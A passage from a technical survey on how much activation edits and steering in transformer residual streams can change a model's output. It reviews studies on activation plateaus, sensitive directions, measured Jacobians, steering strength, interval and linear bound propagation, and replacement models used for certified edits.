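Most of these experiments report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new next-token distributions, rather than changes in logits. The KL divergence is the average of log(original probability / new probability), weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 connects the two quantities:

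KL divergence ≤ ¼ · (change in logits)²

where the change is the Euclidean length over the whole logit vector. A KL divergence of 0.5 therefore shows that the logits moved by at least 1.41. If an edit of length 50 caused it, K is at least 0.028. This is a weak lower bound, partly because adding the same number to every logit leaves the KL divergence at zero.

For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes under the original probabilities. If the logits change in proportion to the edit's length, the KL divergence grows with the square of that length, so its curve starts out flat even though the logits change from the start.

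### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, perturbed the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 after its first block. They used 10-token pieces of web text, changed only the last token's vector and measured the KL divergence at the output. They either moved the vector in a straight line or rotated it without changing its length.

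Rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the experiment was repeated from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, the KL divergence began to rise immediately. The squaring effect applies equally to both starting points, so it can't explain the difference.

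In the running example, an edit of length 10 turns a vector of length 27.7 by at most 21 degrees, which is well inside such a plateau. If the edit's direction behaved like a random one, the edit would hardly change the output, although the best limit so far on the change in a single logit is the range cap of 55.

Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted the plateaus from a theory of error correction. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, so each active feature produces a little noise along the others. To compute reliably, the model should suppress small amounts of activity in many features at once, and a random perturbation produces this kind of activity. The plateaus fit this theory, but Heimersheim and Mendel warn that GPT-2's behavior on unusual activations may have simpler explanations.

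Training produces the plateaus. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's activation to another's and tracked the output. In trained models they found large regions where the output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP units switched on or off along the way. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

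If the output changes by the same amount across a narrower boundary, the slope there is steeper, which can raise the Lipschitz constant. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive at most real activations while increasing its worst-case sensitivity.

Activations assembled from dictionary features don't behave quite like real ones either. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built synthetic activations by adding autoencoder features, in some cases matching real ones in how many features are active together and how similar their directions are. From each starting point, real or synthetic, it moved towards a random activation and measured how far it could go before the stream at layer 11 changed by 20. The plateaus around the synthetic activations were less pronounced than those around real ones. A large feature edit may likewise move the stream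 to where the model is more sensitive than it is on text.

### A baseline that removed the original activation

Heimersheim and Mendel also tested whether the model's output is more sensitive to some directions than others. They moved one real activation towards another, reasoning that the difference between two activations consists of a limited number of features. The output changed sooner than when they moved towards a random activation, which seemed to show that the model responds more strongly to feature directions.

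Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. Moving an activation x towards a target t adds a multiple of t − x, which weakens x as well as adding t. Their new baselines use the difference between two other activations, so the direction doesn't include x.

They perturbed the residual stream halfway through the same model by lengths from 0 to 101, at every position of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For comparison, two real activations at that depth are about 82 apart on average. Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than those that didn't. With the new baselines, differences between real activations had nearly the same effect as random differences with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since noted in the earlier report that he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions.

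Lee and Heimersheim relate this to an observation by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that removing a feature changes the output much more than doubling it. Both edits have the same length, because one subtracts fᵢvᵢ and the other adds it. The target inequality therefore gives the same limit for both, and K must be large enough to cover the larger change from removal.

(The lengths in this experiment are per token. The Euclidean length over all 128 positions is about 11 times as large.)

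### Autoencoder errors and autoencoder features

The same choice of baseline affected a puzzling result about autoencoders. An earlier experiment on the smallest GPT-2 replaced activations in the residual stream with their autoencoder reconstructions. Depending on the layer, the resulting KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times that from a random move of the same length. The gap remained when the experiment changed only one token, so similar errors adding up across positions couldn't fully explain it. The autoencoders seemed to be losing exactly the information the model needs.

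For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the logit change, so a factor of 2.2 to 4.5 in KL divergence corresponds to a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.1 in the logit change. More importantly, the random moves were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the model is more sensitive to the directions in which they normally vary than to uniformly random ones.

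Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and confirmed the original gap, but most of it disappeared when they compared against random directions with realistic covariance. In the middle of the network, reconstructions and these random moves had almost the same effect across several autoencoders, although at other depths one or the other had a larger effect. Reconstruction errors are therefore still harmful, about as much as other realistic changes of the same length, which is a further reason to leave the error term alone when editing a feature.

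Lee and Heimersheim then tested the directions of single features. For each token, they chose a random feature that was not active in the sequence and added its direction at various strengths. Directions from every kind of autoencoder they tested had more effect than uniformly random ones. Some had more effect than the realistic baseline, and some had less.

Adding a feature direction at a fixed length consistently changed the output more when the direction came from a sparser autoencoder, one that uses fewer features per token. One explanation is that sparser autoencoders find directions that matter more to the model. Another, given in a longer account of the study by Lee (2024), is that these directions may simply lie closer to those in which activations vary most.

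They also tried autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of only its activations. At about 30 active features per token, the features of these autoencoders surprisingly had the smallest effects, perhaps because their directions are spread more evenly over the whole space.

Lee also reports that short edits changed the residual stream at layer 11 in proportion to their length. The corresponding KL curves had a plateau followed by a roughly linear rise. At least part of the plateau must therefore come from the squaring effect, and the local Lipschitz constant there is small but not zero.

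### Contrastive directions in larger models

Researchers can also find a feature direction without an autoencoder. They take two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as the same sentences in English and in Mandarin, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. The result is called a contrastive direction.

Preliminary tests on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B compared contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender with autoencoder features and random directions. Each test rotated the last token's activation in an early layer and measured how far the residual stream moved at the second-to-last layer. Contrastive directions had a strong effect at much smaller angles than the other two kinds. Autoencoder features behaved like random directions in most cases, even when the tests used the features most active on the prompt.

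Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, followed this up with a different test. They asked whether a model is more sensitive to each of two directions than to a mixture of them. They modeled the response as a function of

w₁|a₁|ᵖ + w₂|a₂|ᵖ

where a₁ and a₂ are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, the weights w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities, and p is an exponent to be fitted. If p = 2, the pure directions have no advantage over mixtures. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger perturbation to produce the same response.

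In Gemma 2-9B, the average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for the autoencoder features most active on a sample of web text. It was 2.03 for both random directions and the principal components of the activations. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B.

The autoencoder result and the preliminary tests measure different things, so both can hold even though they seem to contradict each other. The fit divides out each direction's sensitivity and compares only the pure directions with their mixtures. An autoencoder feature can therefore need as large a perturbation as a random direction and still have a small advantage over its own mixtures.

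The advantage is small in every case. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a perturbation 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure one, which is about 5 percent larger for p = 2.3. If the same formula held for 100 features, an even mixture would need a perturbation about 35 percent larger. Differences between individual directions are much larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive direction had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive one, measured by KL divergence. A single K must be large enough to cover the most responsive direction, so it overestimates the effect of nearly all the others.

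A local analysis cannot account for an exponent above 2. For an infinitesimal edit v, the squared change in a later layer is ‖Jv‖², where J is the Jacobian. This is quadratic in v, so p is always 2. The extra sensitivity to feature directions appears only when the perturbation is large enough to leave the plateau, so no Jacobian at a single point can capture it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are cautious about what the exponent means, because plateaus might reflect general robustness learned in training rather than a mechanism specific to features. Their early attempts to search for features by maximizing p also found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

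### Measured Jacobians

The Jacobian from a middle layer to the logits would give the local constant that is easiest to compare with K, but recent measurements mostly don't extend to the logits. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that a Jacobian for a whole sequence takes too much memory to compute and store directly, so it handles the components of each block separately.

Measuring one block at a time leaves out how the blocks combine, and it can also leave out effects within a block. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computed 1,000 exact Jacobians for each layer of models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, but passed only a single token through each block, so attention always gave that token a weight of 1. These Jacobians therefore omit every effect of changing the attention weights. Those effects accounted for 200 of the 201 in the earlier bound for one attention head.

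In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks, *No Free Swap* (2026) estimated the spectral norm of each layer's residual Jacobian. It fell from about 18 at the first layer to about 0.75 at layer 20, and the averages in layers 12 to 18 were between 0.76 and 1.02. These norms are small compared with the global constants, which have to allow for a LayerNorm slope of 316. But even with the averages for layers 12 to 18, the residual rule still allows a small change to grow by a factor of up to about 84 across those seven layers.

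The actual growth is probably lower because the layers stretch different directions. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared the largest stretch in each layer with the stretch of the whole stack in Pythia, a family of openly released models. The directions that consecutive layers expanded most were not aligned, so the largest stretches of the individual layers overstated the total. Training increased the stretch in every layer, but the average stretch of the whole stack settled early while the averages for individual layers kept changing.

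Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, measured a longer stretch of the network, computing exact Jacobians from the middle block to the last one in four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used 96 prompts and 768 Jacobians per model. Each Jacobian describes how a change at one token affects the stream at the next token. The measurements therefore exclude the identity path, which carries a change forward only at its own position. They also exclude the final normalization and the unembedding.

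Ostrow and colleagues mainly study an interpretability tool that averages such Jacobians over many prompts. Averaging can hide sensitivity. If a feature raises a logit by 3 per unit on half of all prompts and lowers it by 3 per unit on the other half, the average derivative is zero, but the local constant on every prompt is at least 3. They show that in real models the singular values of the average Jacobian can also differ greatly from those of individual Jacobians. An average Jacobian with a small norm is therefore not evidence that K is small.

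### What happens as steering gets stronger

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies the whole range from weak to very strong edits. Each edit adds αv to the residual stream, where v is a concept's contrastive direction and α is the steering strength. The theory uses a simplified model in which the steered vector goes straight to the unembedding. In this model, the logits change exactly in proportion to α, and the shape of the probability curves comes from softmax alone.

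For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability on prompts with the concept minus its average on prompts without it. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the steered probability of z is proportional to

(original probability of z) · exp(αM(z))

As α grows, a token's probability rises while its M(z) is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps rising because probability moves towards tokens with high M, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely.

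Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 1, 9 and 90 percent and have M values of 2, 1 and 0. The middle token's probability rises from 9 to 32 percent at α = 2.25, then falls to 2 percent at α = 6, when the first token has nearly all the probability. The logit differences change at a constant rate throughout.

The total probability of the target concept instead rises along an S-shaped curve towards an upper limit, without turning back down. The cross-entropy, which measures how badly the model predicts real text, has its minimum at α = 0 and grows with α² nearby. It has no linear term because the theory assumes the model already fits the data perfectly, so a small step in either direction makes its predictions slightly worse.

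For a similar loss, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that the curvature depends largely on the Jacobian of the remaining layers and much less on the choice of target behavior.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and lying, usually at every token of the prompt. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, while those of a few tokens kept rising. When they steered strongly towards joy, for example, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

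They sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength and had another language model judge whether the concept appeared. The curves of concept presence against strength were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions included some cases where steering made the model repeat punctuation, and one where the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil, which produced a false early peak. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of that peak. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U around α = 0 and leveled off at high strengths in every model.

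The simplified model doesn't explain this leveling off in cross-entropy, because its logits grow without limit. In a real transformer they can't, because of the range cap from the final normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1 that if v is nonzero at every token, then as α grows

logits → W · LN(v)

where W is the unembedding matrix, and that for large negative α they approach W · LN(−v). The prompt doesn't appear in either limit. (With LayerNorm, v must also have coordinates that are not all equal.)

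The proof makes the earlier argument about very strong steering precise by expressing the final stream as x + αv + R(α). Here x is the original stream at the edited layer, and R(α), the total that later units add, stays bounded however large α becomes.

The limit may apply only to extremely long edits. In the running example, suppose the original stream and the output of each of the 24 units have length at most 27.7. Then x and R(α) together have length at most 693. An edit of length 6,930 is ten times as long, so a logit with an unembedding row of length 1 is guaranteed to be within 2.8 of its limit. The proposition gives no useful information for an edit of length 10.

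### Why one constant cannot describe the whole curve

Suppose, as a made-up example, that one logit follows the curve 50 / (1 + exp((30 − s)/2)) as an edit's length s grows. The logit stays near 0 at first, rises quickly around s = 30 and levels off at 50. The steepest slope is 6.25, at s = 30, so the curve's Lipschitz constant is 6.25.

| Edit length | Change in logit | Change ÷ length | Limit with K = 6.25 |
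|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 62.5 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.83 | 187.5 |
| 36 | 47.6 | 1.32 | 225 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 625 |

The Lipschitz constant accurately describes only the steep part of the curve. For very long edits, the logit levels off, but the Lipschitz limit keeps growing with the edit's length. On this plateau, the limit is about 28,000 times the actual change, and a range cap of 50 would be much tighter.

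A smaller constant taken from the plateau would underestimate the change. The slope at s = 0 is about 0.000008, and multiplying it by an edit length of 40 predicts a change of 0.0003, but the actual change is almost 50. A ratio measured at a length of 10 would be just as misleading, because the data up to that point show no sign of the later rise.

For edits starting from s = 0, the ratio never exceeds 1.33, so 1.33 would be a valid multiplier for this prompt and direction. The constant of 6.25 is larger because it must hold between any two points on the curve, including when another prompt's stream already lies at s = 29.

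## Can one edit on one prompt be bounded more tightly?

A Lipschitz constant covers every pair of inputs, but one edit to one prompt involves only the streams on the straight line from the original stream to the edited one. A bound for that line can use the prompt's attention weights, its σ at each token and the feature's direction.

If the prompt, direction and strength are all fixed, a bound is unnecessary, because running the model with and without the edit gives the exact change in the logits. A bound is useful when something still varies, such as the strength of the edit or the rest of the residual stream.

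### The change as an integral along the edit

Let g be the part of the network after the edit, which turns the stream x into logits. Suppose the edit adds av, where v has length 1. (For a removal, v points against the feature.) The fundamental theorem of calculus gives

g(x + av) − g(x) = ∫₀ᵃ J(x + sv) v ds

where J is the Jacobian of g. The product Jv is the rate at which the logits change as the stream moves along v, and adding up these rates over the whole path gives the total change. The identity is exact for an edit of any length.

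The logits therefore change by at most a times the greatest length of Jv on the path. This bound is never larger than the Lipschitz bound for any domain that contains the path, and it can be much smaller because it depends only on the inputs on the path and the direction v. Automatic differentiation can compute Jv at one point without building J, using about as much compute as a few runs of the model.

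Computing Jv at a few points gives only an estimate. The made-up logit curve from the previous section rises from 0 to 50 around s = 30. For an edit of length 60, the true change is 50, but the trapezoid rule gives about 6.6 when the slope is sampled every 20 units and 66 when it is sampled every 10.

A certificate requires a limit on how fast the slope can change between samples. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of length, then the slope at any point differs from the slope at the nearest sample by at most M times the distance between them. For this curve, M is about 1.2. Sampling every 1 unit then bounds the total change at about 68, and sampling every 0.1 units bounds it at about 52.

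In a transformer, M has to be computed from the weights. By the chain rule, the second derivative of g(h(x)) is the slope of g times the curvature of h, plus the curvature of g times the squared slope of h. Any layer-by-layer bound on M therefore contains the layers' Lipschitz constants, some of them squared.

Softmax alone is easy to control. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, applies the same integral to it and bounds the Jacobian along the whole path at once. If some scores rise and others fall, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest change in score. ReLU networks are also easy to control, because their slope along a line is constant until a neuron switches on or off. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that in a network with one hidden layer,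 steering shifts a logit in exact proportion to the steering strength until the first such switch.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that if a tester sees only a model's outputs, no finite set of deterministic tests can certify that an edit has removed a skill. For any such set, they construct an edited network that passes every test but keeps the skill in a narrow band between two test points. One example passes 40,401 tests on a grid but keeps the skill in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training produced three such networks among 160 small ones with four or five inputs. A similarly narrow spike could lie between two samples on an edit's path, and only an analysis of the weights can rule it out.

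### A safe push from three derivatives

A cheaper approach is to measure the output's derivatives at the starting point and estimate how far a straight-line prediction can be trusted. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, does this for the model's loss. It takes the slope g₁, the curvature g₂ and the third derivative g₃ along the direction, and looks for the push α at which the quadratic and cubic terms together reach a chosen fraction τ of the linear one:

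½|g₂|α + ⅙|g₃|α² = τ|g₁|

The default τ is 0.5. The author tested the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters, including two that are not transformers. The predicted push correlated with the measured length over which the response stayed roughly linear, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.80. At the usual strength, which adds the direction once, the linearity test failed on 92 percent of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

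The author says that the formula does not bound terms beyond the cubic one. At s = 0 on the made-up logit curve, the formula gives a safe push of 1.58. The correction at that push should be at most 50 percent of the linear prediction, but it is 52 percent because the formula leaves those terms out. This error is small, but the three derivatives at s = 0 do not limit the rise at s = 30.

Useful edits may also have to exceed the safe push. On a benchmark for making models forget dangerous knowledge, the standard strength was 3 to 54 times the formula's value, depending on τ. A version that used the formula's value instead removed less of the knowledge and did more damage to the model's other abilities.

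### Carrying a radius through the network

A proof can avoid sampling by tracking a radius r, the most that any token's vector can have moved by a given depth, and using the steepest slope within that radius. Suppose that in the running example σ is 1 at every token and layer before the edit, and every attention unit and MLP has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The floor on σ limits LayerNorm's slope to 1/(1 − r/27.7), so each sublayer changes the radius to

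r + r/(1 − r/27.7)

| | Radius | Lowest possible σ | Steepest LayerNorm slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sublayer | 10 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| After one sublayer | 26 | 0.07 | 13.4 |
| After two sublayers | 370 | 0.003 | 316 |

After two sublayers there is no longer a guarantee on σ, so every later LayerNorm may be as steep as the global constant allows. Using the angle through which the edit can turn each vector gives smaller radii, 20 and then 42. But a change of length 42 can still reverse a centered vector of length 27.7, so this method also loses the guarantee after two sublayers.

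The floor holds through all 24 sublayers only if the edit is shorter than about 0.000001. Later edits are easier to bound. An edit of length 1 just before the last block reaches a radius of 4.2 after the block's two sublayers, and can move a logit whose unembedding row has length 1 by at most 5.

A larger σ tightens the bound considerably. If σ were 10 at every token and layer, the original edit of length 10 would reach a radius of about 159 after 24 sublayers, with the floor still in place. The logit could move by at most 37, which is below the range cap of 55. So a bound on a specific prompt can be tighter than the cap even for an edit before the first block, if the stream vectors are long enough and the units amplify changes little enough.

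Real attention units probably have larger Lipschitz constants than that. With the constant of 201 from the earlier example and σ = 1, the radius is already about 3,200 after one sublayer.

### An exact answer just before the final normalization

For an edit after the last block, only the final normalization and the unembedding remain, and simple algebra gives the new logits exactly. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, work this out for RMSNorm. Let h be the final stream at one token, W the unembedding matrix and G the diagonal matrix of learned scales. Ignoring the tiny ε, the logits are

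ℓ(h) = W G h / rms(h)

Subtracting c times a unit direction u from h changes the numerator by a fixed vector and the denominator by a single number, so

ℓ(h − cu) = [rms(h) / rms(h − cu)] · [ℓ(h) − (c / rms(h)) · W G u]

The edit shifts the logits along the fixed vector WGu and then multiplies them all by the same positive factor. Dang and Ngo state this for removing a fraction s of the stream's component along u. The factor is then 1/√(1 − s(2 − s)κ²), where κ is the cosine of the angle between h and u.

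Suppose the running example's edit happens here instead, in a model with RMSNorm, where rms(h) = 1 and the feature is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Then κ = 0.36 and the factor is 1.07. The edit subtracts 10 times the matching entry of WGu from each logit, then multiplies the result by this factor.

Rescaling does not change which token ranks highest. A token that leads a rival by 5 logits therefore keeps its lead exactly when its entry in WGu exceeds the rival's by less than 0.5. If the rows of WG had length 1 and the feature pointed in a random direction, a typical entry would be about 0.036 and the largest of the 50,257 entries around 0.15. Editing such a feature could not overturn a lead of 5, but editing a feature that points towards one token's row could.

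This test is exact, needs no Lipschitz constant, and uses the same vector WGu for every prompt. (For LayerNorm, the same formula holds after subtracting the mean from both h and u, but the learned bias adds a fixed amount to each logit after the rescaling.)

Without the normalization, the calculation is simpler still. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which raised its loss by only 0.0087. The model also used sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Somani then built a small circuit that chooses a closing quotation mark. When the logits are linear, the largest safe change per coordinate is the lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding rows.

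Over 1,280 prompts, the smallest such radius was 0.01515. A change of that size in each of the 768 coordinates would have a length of about 0.42. The certificate covers only changes at the final residual stream, and it applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. Somani concluded that "we must build the object we can verify" after failing to verify circuits discovered in the trained model.

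### Interval and linear bound propagation

Edits made earlier pass through attention and MLPs. Verifiers, programs that prove properties of a network for a whole set of inputs, carry bounds forward through each of these operations.

The simplest method replaces every number with an interval. Attention gives a token the smallest weight when that token has its lowest possible score and all the others have their highest. It gives the largest weight in the opposite case. If two tokens have scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The interval for a product of two numbers runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints.

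Intervals lose information about how quantities depend on one another. Suppose a change scales a centered vector by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. LayerNorm's numerator and σ both scale by that factor, so the output stays the same. With separate intervals for the two, the quotient could be anywhere between a third and three times its original value.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of these connections. CROWN, a widely used version, encloses each quantity between two linear functions of the input. For an exponential, the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over the interval lies above the curve, and a tangent lies below it. Products and division have similar linear bounds. The verifier substitutes these bounds backwards through the network until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the original change, whose extremes are easy to find. *Precise Verification of Transformers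 through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that self-attention needs special treatment because it combines two matrix products with a softmax.

Even with the best linear bounds, handling one operation at a time can give a very loose result. Ataei's simplest example is the variance inside LayerNorm. If a vector can move a distance of up to ρ in any direction, the squares of its coordinates' changes add up to at most ρ². A method that squares each coordinate separately must allow every coordinate to reach its maximum at once. With 768 coordinates, this makes the term 767 times too large.

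Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, removed another source of looseness. If each attention score can be anywhere in a known interval, the weighted average of the values is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. A program can find this maximum by sorting the values and checking every possible cutoff. *Vertex-Softmax* proves that no valid method can give a tighter bound from the score intervals alone, so any improvement has to use the connection between the scores, or between a token's score and its value.

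### What transformer verifiers have certified

The first transformer verifiers worked on small classifiers. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) knew of two earlier lines of work, both on sentiment classification. They computed exact robustness for a transformer that predicts when a car will leave its lane. To make this possible, they used sparsemax, and they left out LayerNorm's division by σ because it made the bounds too loose. Their transformers were generally more accurate than MLPs of similar size but tended to be less robust.

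Ataei recently certified all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, one at a time, on five prompts of about 20 tokens. Each certificate bounds the head's output along one chosen direction when every normalized token vector can move in any direction by up to a given fraction of its length.

Ataei's certificate treats the head as a whole. Its variables include the products of attention weights and token changes, which links each token's attention weight to the value the head takes from that token. Without this link, a bound can combine a token's highest weight with its best value even if any change that raises one lowers the other.

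The table shows how far each bound exceeds the worst case a search found, as a percentage of the difference between the highest and lowest outputs in the allowed set. The figures are medians for heads that attend to five tokens.

| Radius, as share of token length | Intervals | CROWN | Ataei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 910% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1,530% | 64% | 4.8% |
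| 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

Ataei's certificate took a median of 22 seconds per head, while CROWN took 0.02 seconds or less. The certificate's overestimate of the output change shrinks with the square of the radius, while the change itself shrinks only in proportion to the radius, so the certificate becomes nearly exact at small radii.

These radii are small compared with feature edits. For a normalized vector of length 27.7, a radius of 1 percent is 0.28, and Ataei computed this certificate only for radii up to 2 percent. The running edit can move the normalized vector by 10.2, or about 37 percent. But Ataei's sets allow much more freedom than an edit to one feature at one token, because every token can move in any direction.

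Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens, if both vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query. If the query stays fixed, the exact worst case is easy to compute, and took a median of 0.13 seconds per head. The fixed-query case applies to an edit at an earlier token, but only in the first attention layer after the edit. In deeper layers the query changes too, because attention has already carried the edit's effects to other positions.

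Ataei leaves whole networks to future work. A test on single GPT-2 blocks suggests how loose bounds become when operations are handled separately, though it measured only the part of a block's response that a linear approximation misses. According to the theory, handling operations separately should overestimate this part by a median factor of 140. CROWN's bounds were even looser at the radii where the theory applies best.

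Uddin and colleagues certified a complete but very small transformer, with softmax, LayerNorm, two layers, four heads and width 64. They blocked attention at chosen positions to remove one skill while keeping another. They then held the edit fixed and varied the token embeddings, limiting the change in each coordinate separately. Using CROWN, they proved that the removed skill stayed absent for changes of up to 0.0091, while an attack first restored it at 0.03. The certified radii for keeping the other skill were 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1.

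The true radii lie in between. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover a prompt with a different word.

The same work includes a certified edit to dictionary features in a toy ReLU network, where one skill is spread over three autoencoder features. Clamping these features provably removed the skill, and the other skill was preserved under input changes of up to 0.064. Deleting the responsible neurons instead raised this limit to 0.100.

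### Replacement models that make effects linear

One can replace or freeze the original model's nonlinear parts instead of bounding them. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the MLPs, then traces how features influence one another and the logits.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the next steps. For a given prompt, researchers add the transcoders' errors as constants, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They also freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt. What remains between one feature and the next is linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the direct effect of a source feature on a target feature as

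source activation × (target encoder · frozen Jacobian · source decoder)

where the decoder is the direction that the source feature writes and the encoder is the direction that the target feature reads. For a logit, the token's unembedding row takes the encoder's place. Doubling the activation doubles the direct effect, however large it is, so within the frozen model there is nothing left to bound.

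The original model responds differently because its attention weights and denominators change with the edit. Since the two models agree on the unedited prompt, the triangle inequality gives

change in original ≤ change in frozen model + replacement error + effect of unfreezing

with both of the last two terms taken at the edited stream.

An edit can change a head's output far more when the attention weights are allowed to change than when they are frozen. In the earlier example with three tokens at 0, 100 and −100, moving the first token to 0.03 moves the head's output by almost 95, but only by 0.01 if the weights are frozen at one third each. Freezing the denominator is a milder problem at the final normalization, where the exact formula gives the denominator's effect. In the example above, freezing it leaves out the 7 percent rescaling.

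Replacement error is hard to control for a different reason. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives the standard bound for a model whose blocks have been replaced one by one. If each replacement differs from its block by at most εᵢ, and block i has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ, then

error at the end ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

Every later block can amplify an earlier error, so each term includes the product of the later blocks' Lipschitz constants. Andric estimated these constants for five of the 22 blocks in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama and got values between 160,000 and 600,000. If every block had a constant of just 100,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to 2 × 10¹⁰² by the last.

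Actual amplification was far smaller than the Lipschitz bound allows. When Andric scaled down the MLP in block 15, that block's output changed by up to 4.26 and the final state by up to 42.23, a factor of about 10. Six blocks with Lipschitz constants of 100,000 each would allow a factor of 10³⁰.

Andric's measured errors also give no guarantee for a transcoder. They come from a few traced prompts, and the replacement blocks were copies of the original weights, so the errors were only numerical differences. A transcoder approximates the MLP, so a certificate would need a limit on its error at the edited stream, where it may not have been measured. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that one 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement chose the same next token 98.7 percent of the time, averaged over unedited prompts.

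The more relevant standard in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is that changes to the replacement should have the same effect as changes to the original. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) gives a reason to check this after an edit. Changing one fact in a model's weights lowered a score of the replacement's quality by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely affected it on related prompts. This edit changed weights rather than features, but it shows that an accurate replacement can become much less accurate after an edit.

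There is a slightly better argument for bounding the effect of unfreezing. It starts with the difference, at each layer, between the outputs of the live and frozen attention or normalization on the same stream. If the MLPs' replacements are frozen too, the later layers are linear, and their combined matrix carries this difference to the logits. This matrix is known, so its norm can replace the product of the layers' worst cases. But the size of each difference depends on how far the live stream has already moved, and bounding that movement requires the same radius calculation that failed after two sublayers.

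### Proofs that use an explanation

Other formal guarantees in interpretability concern whether an explanation of a network is right. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits, small parts of a network, that provably agree with the whole model. One guarantee covers every input in a continuous region, and the other covers continuous ranges of values for the activations outside the circuit. The second is close to a certificate for feature edits, but the experiments used vision models, not language models.

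*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a model's accuracy, using an explanation of the model to shorten the proof. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a width of 32 and one attention head, with no MLP or normalization. The head gives exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

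Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and proves that the average accuracy is 99.92 percent. A proof that treats the attention scores, the copied values and the direct path separately takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy. Proofs that rely more on the explanation take about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2 percent.

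*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general principle that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible. Gross and colleagues call these omitted parts structureless errors, and found that their worst-case effects can compound quickly even when the measured noise is small.

The accuracy a proof can guarantee depends heavily on how it bounds the remainders. For models that are almost always right, one of the shorter proofs guaranteed 63.3 percent accuracy. When the proof used only singular values to bound the remainder of one matrix, the guarantee fell to 0.0003 percent.

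## Can a transformer be built with a small Lipschitz constant, and at what cost?

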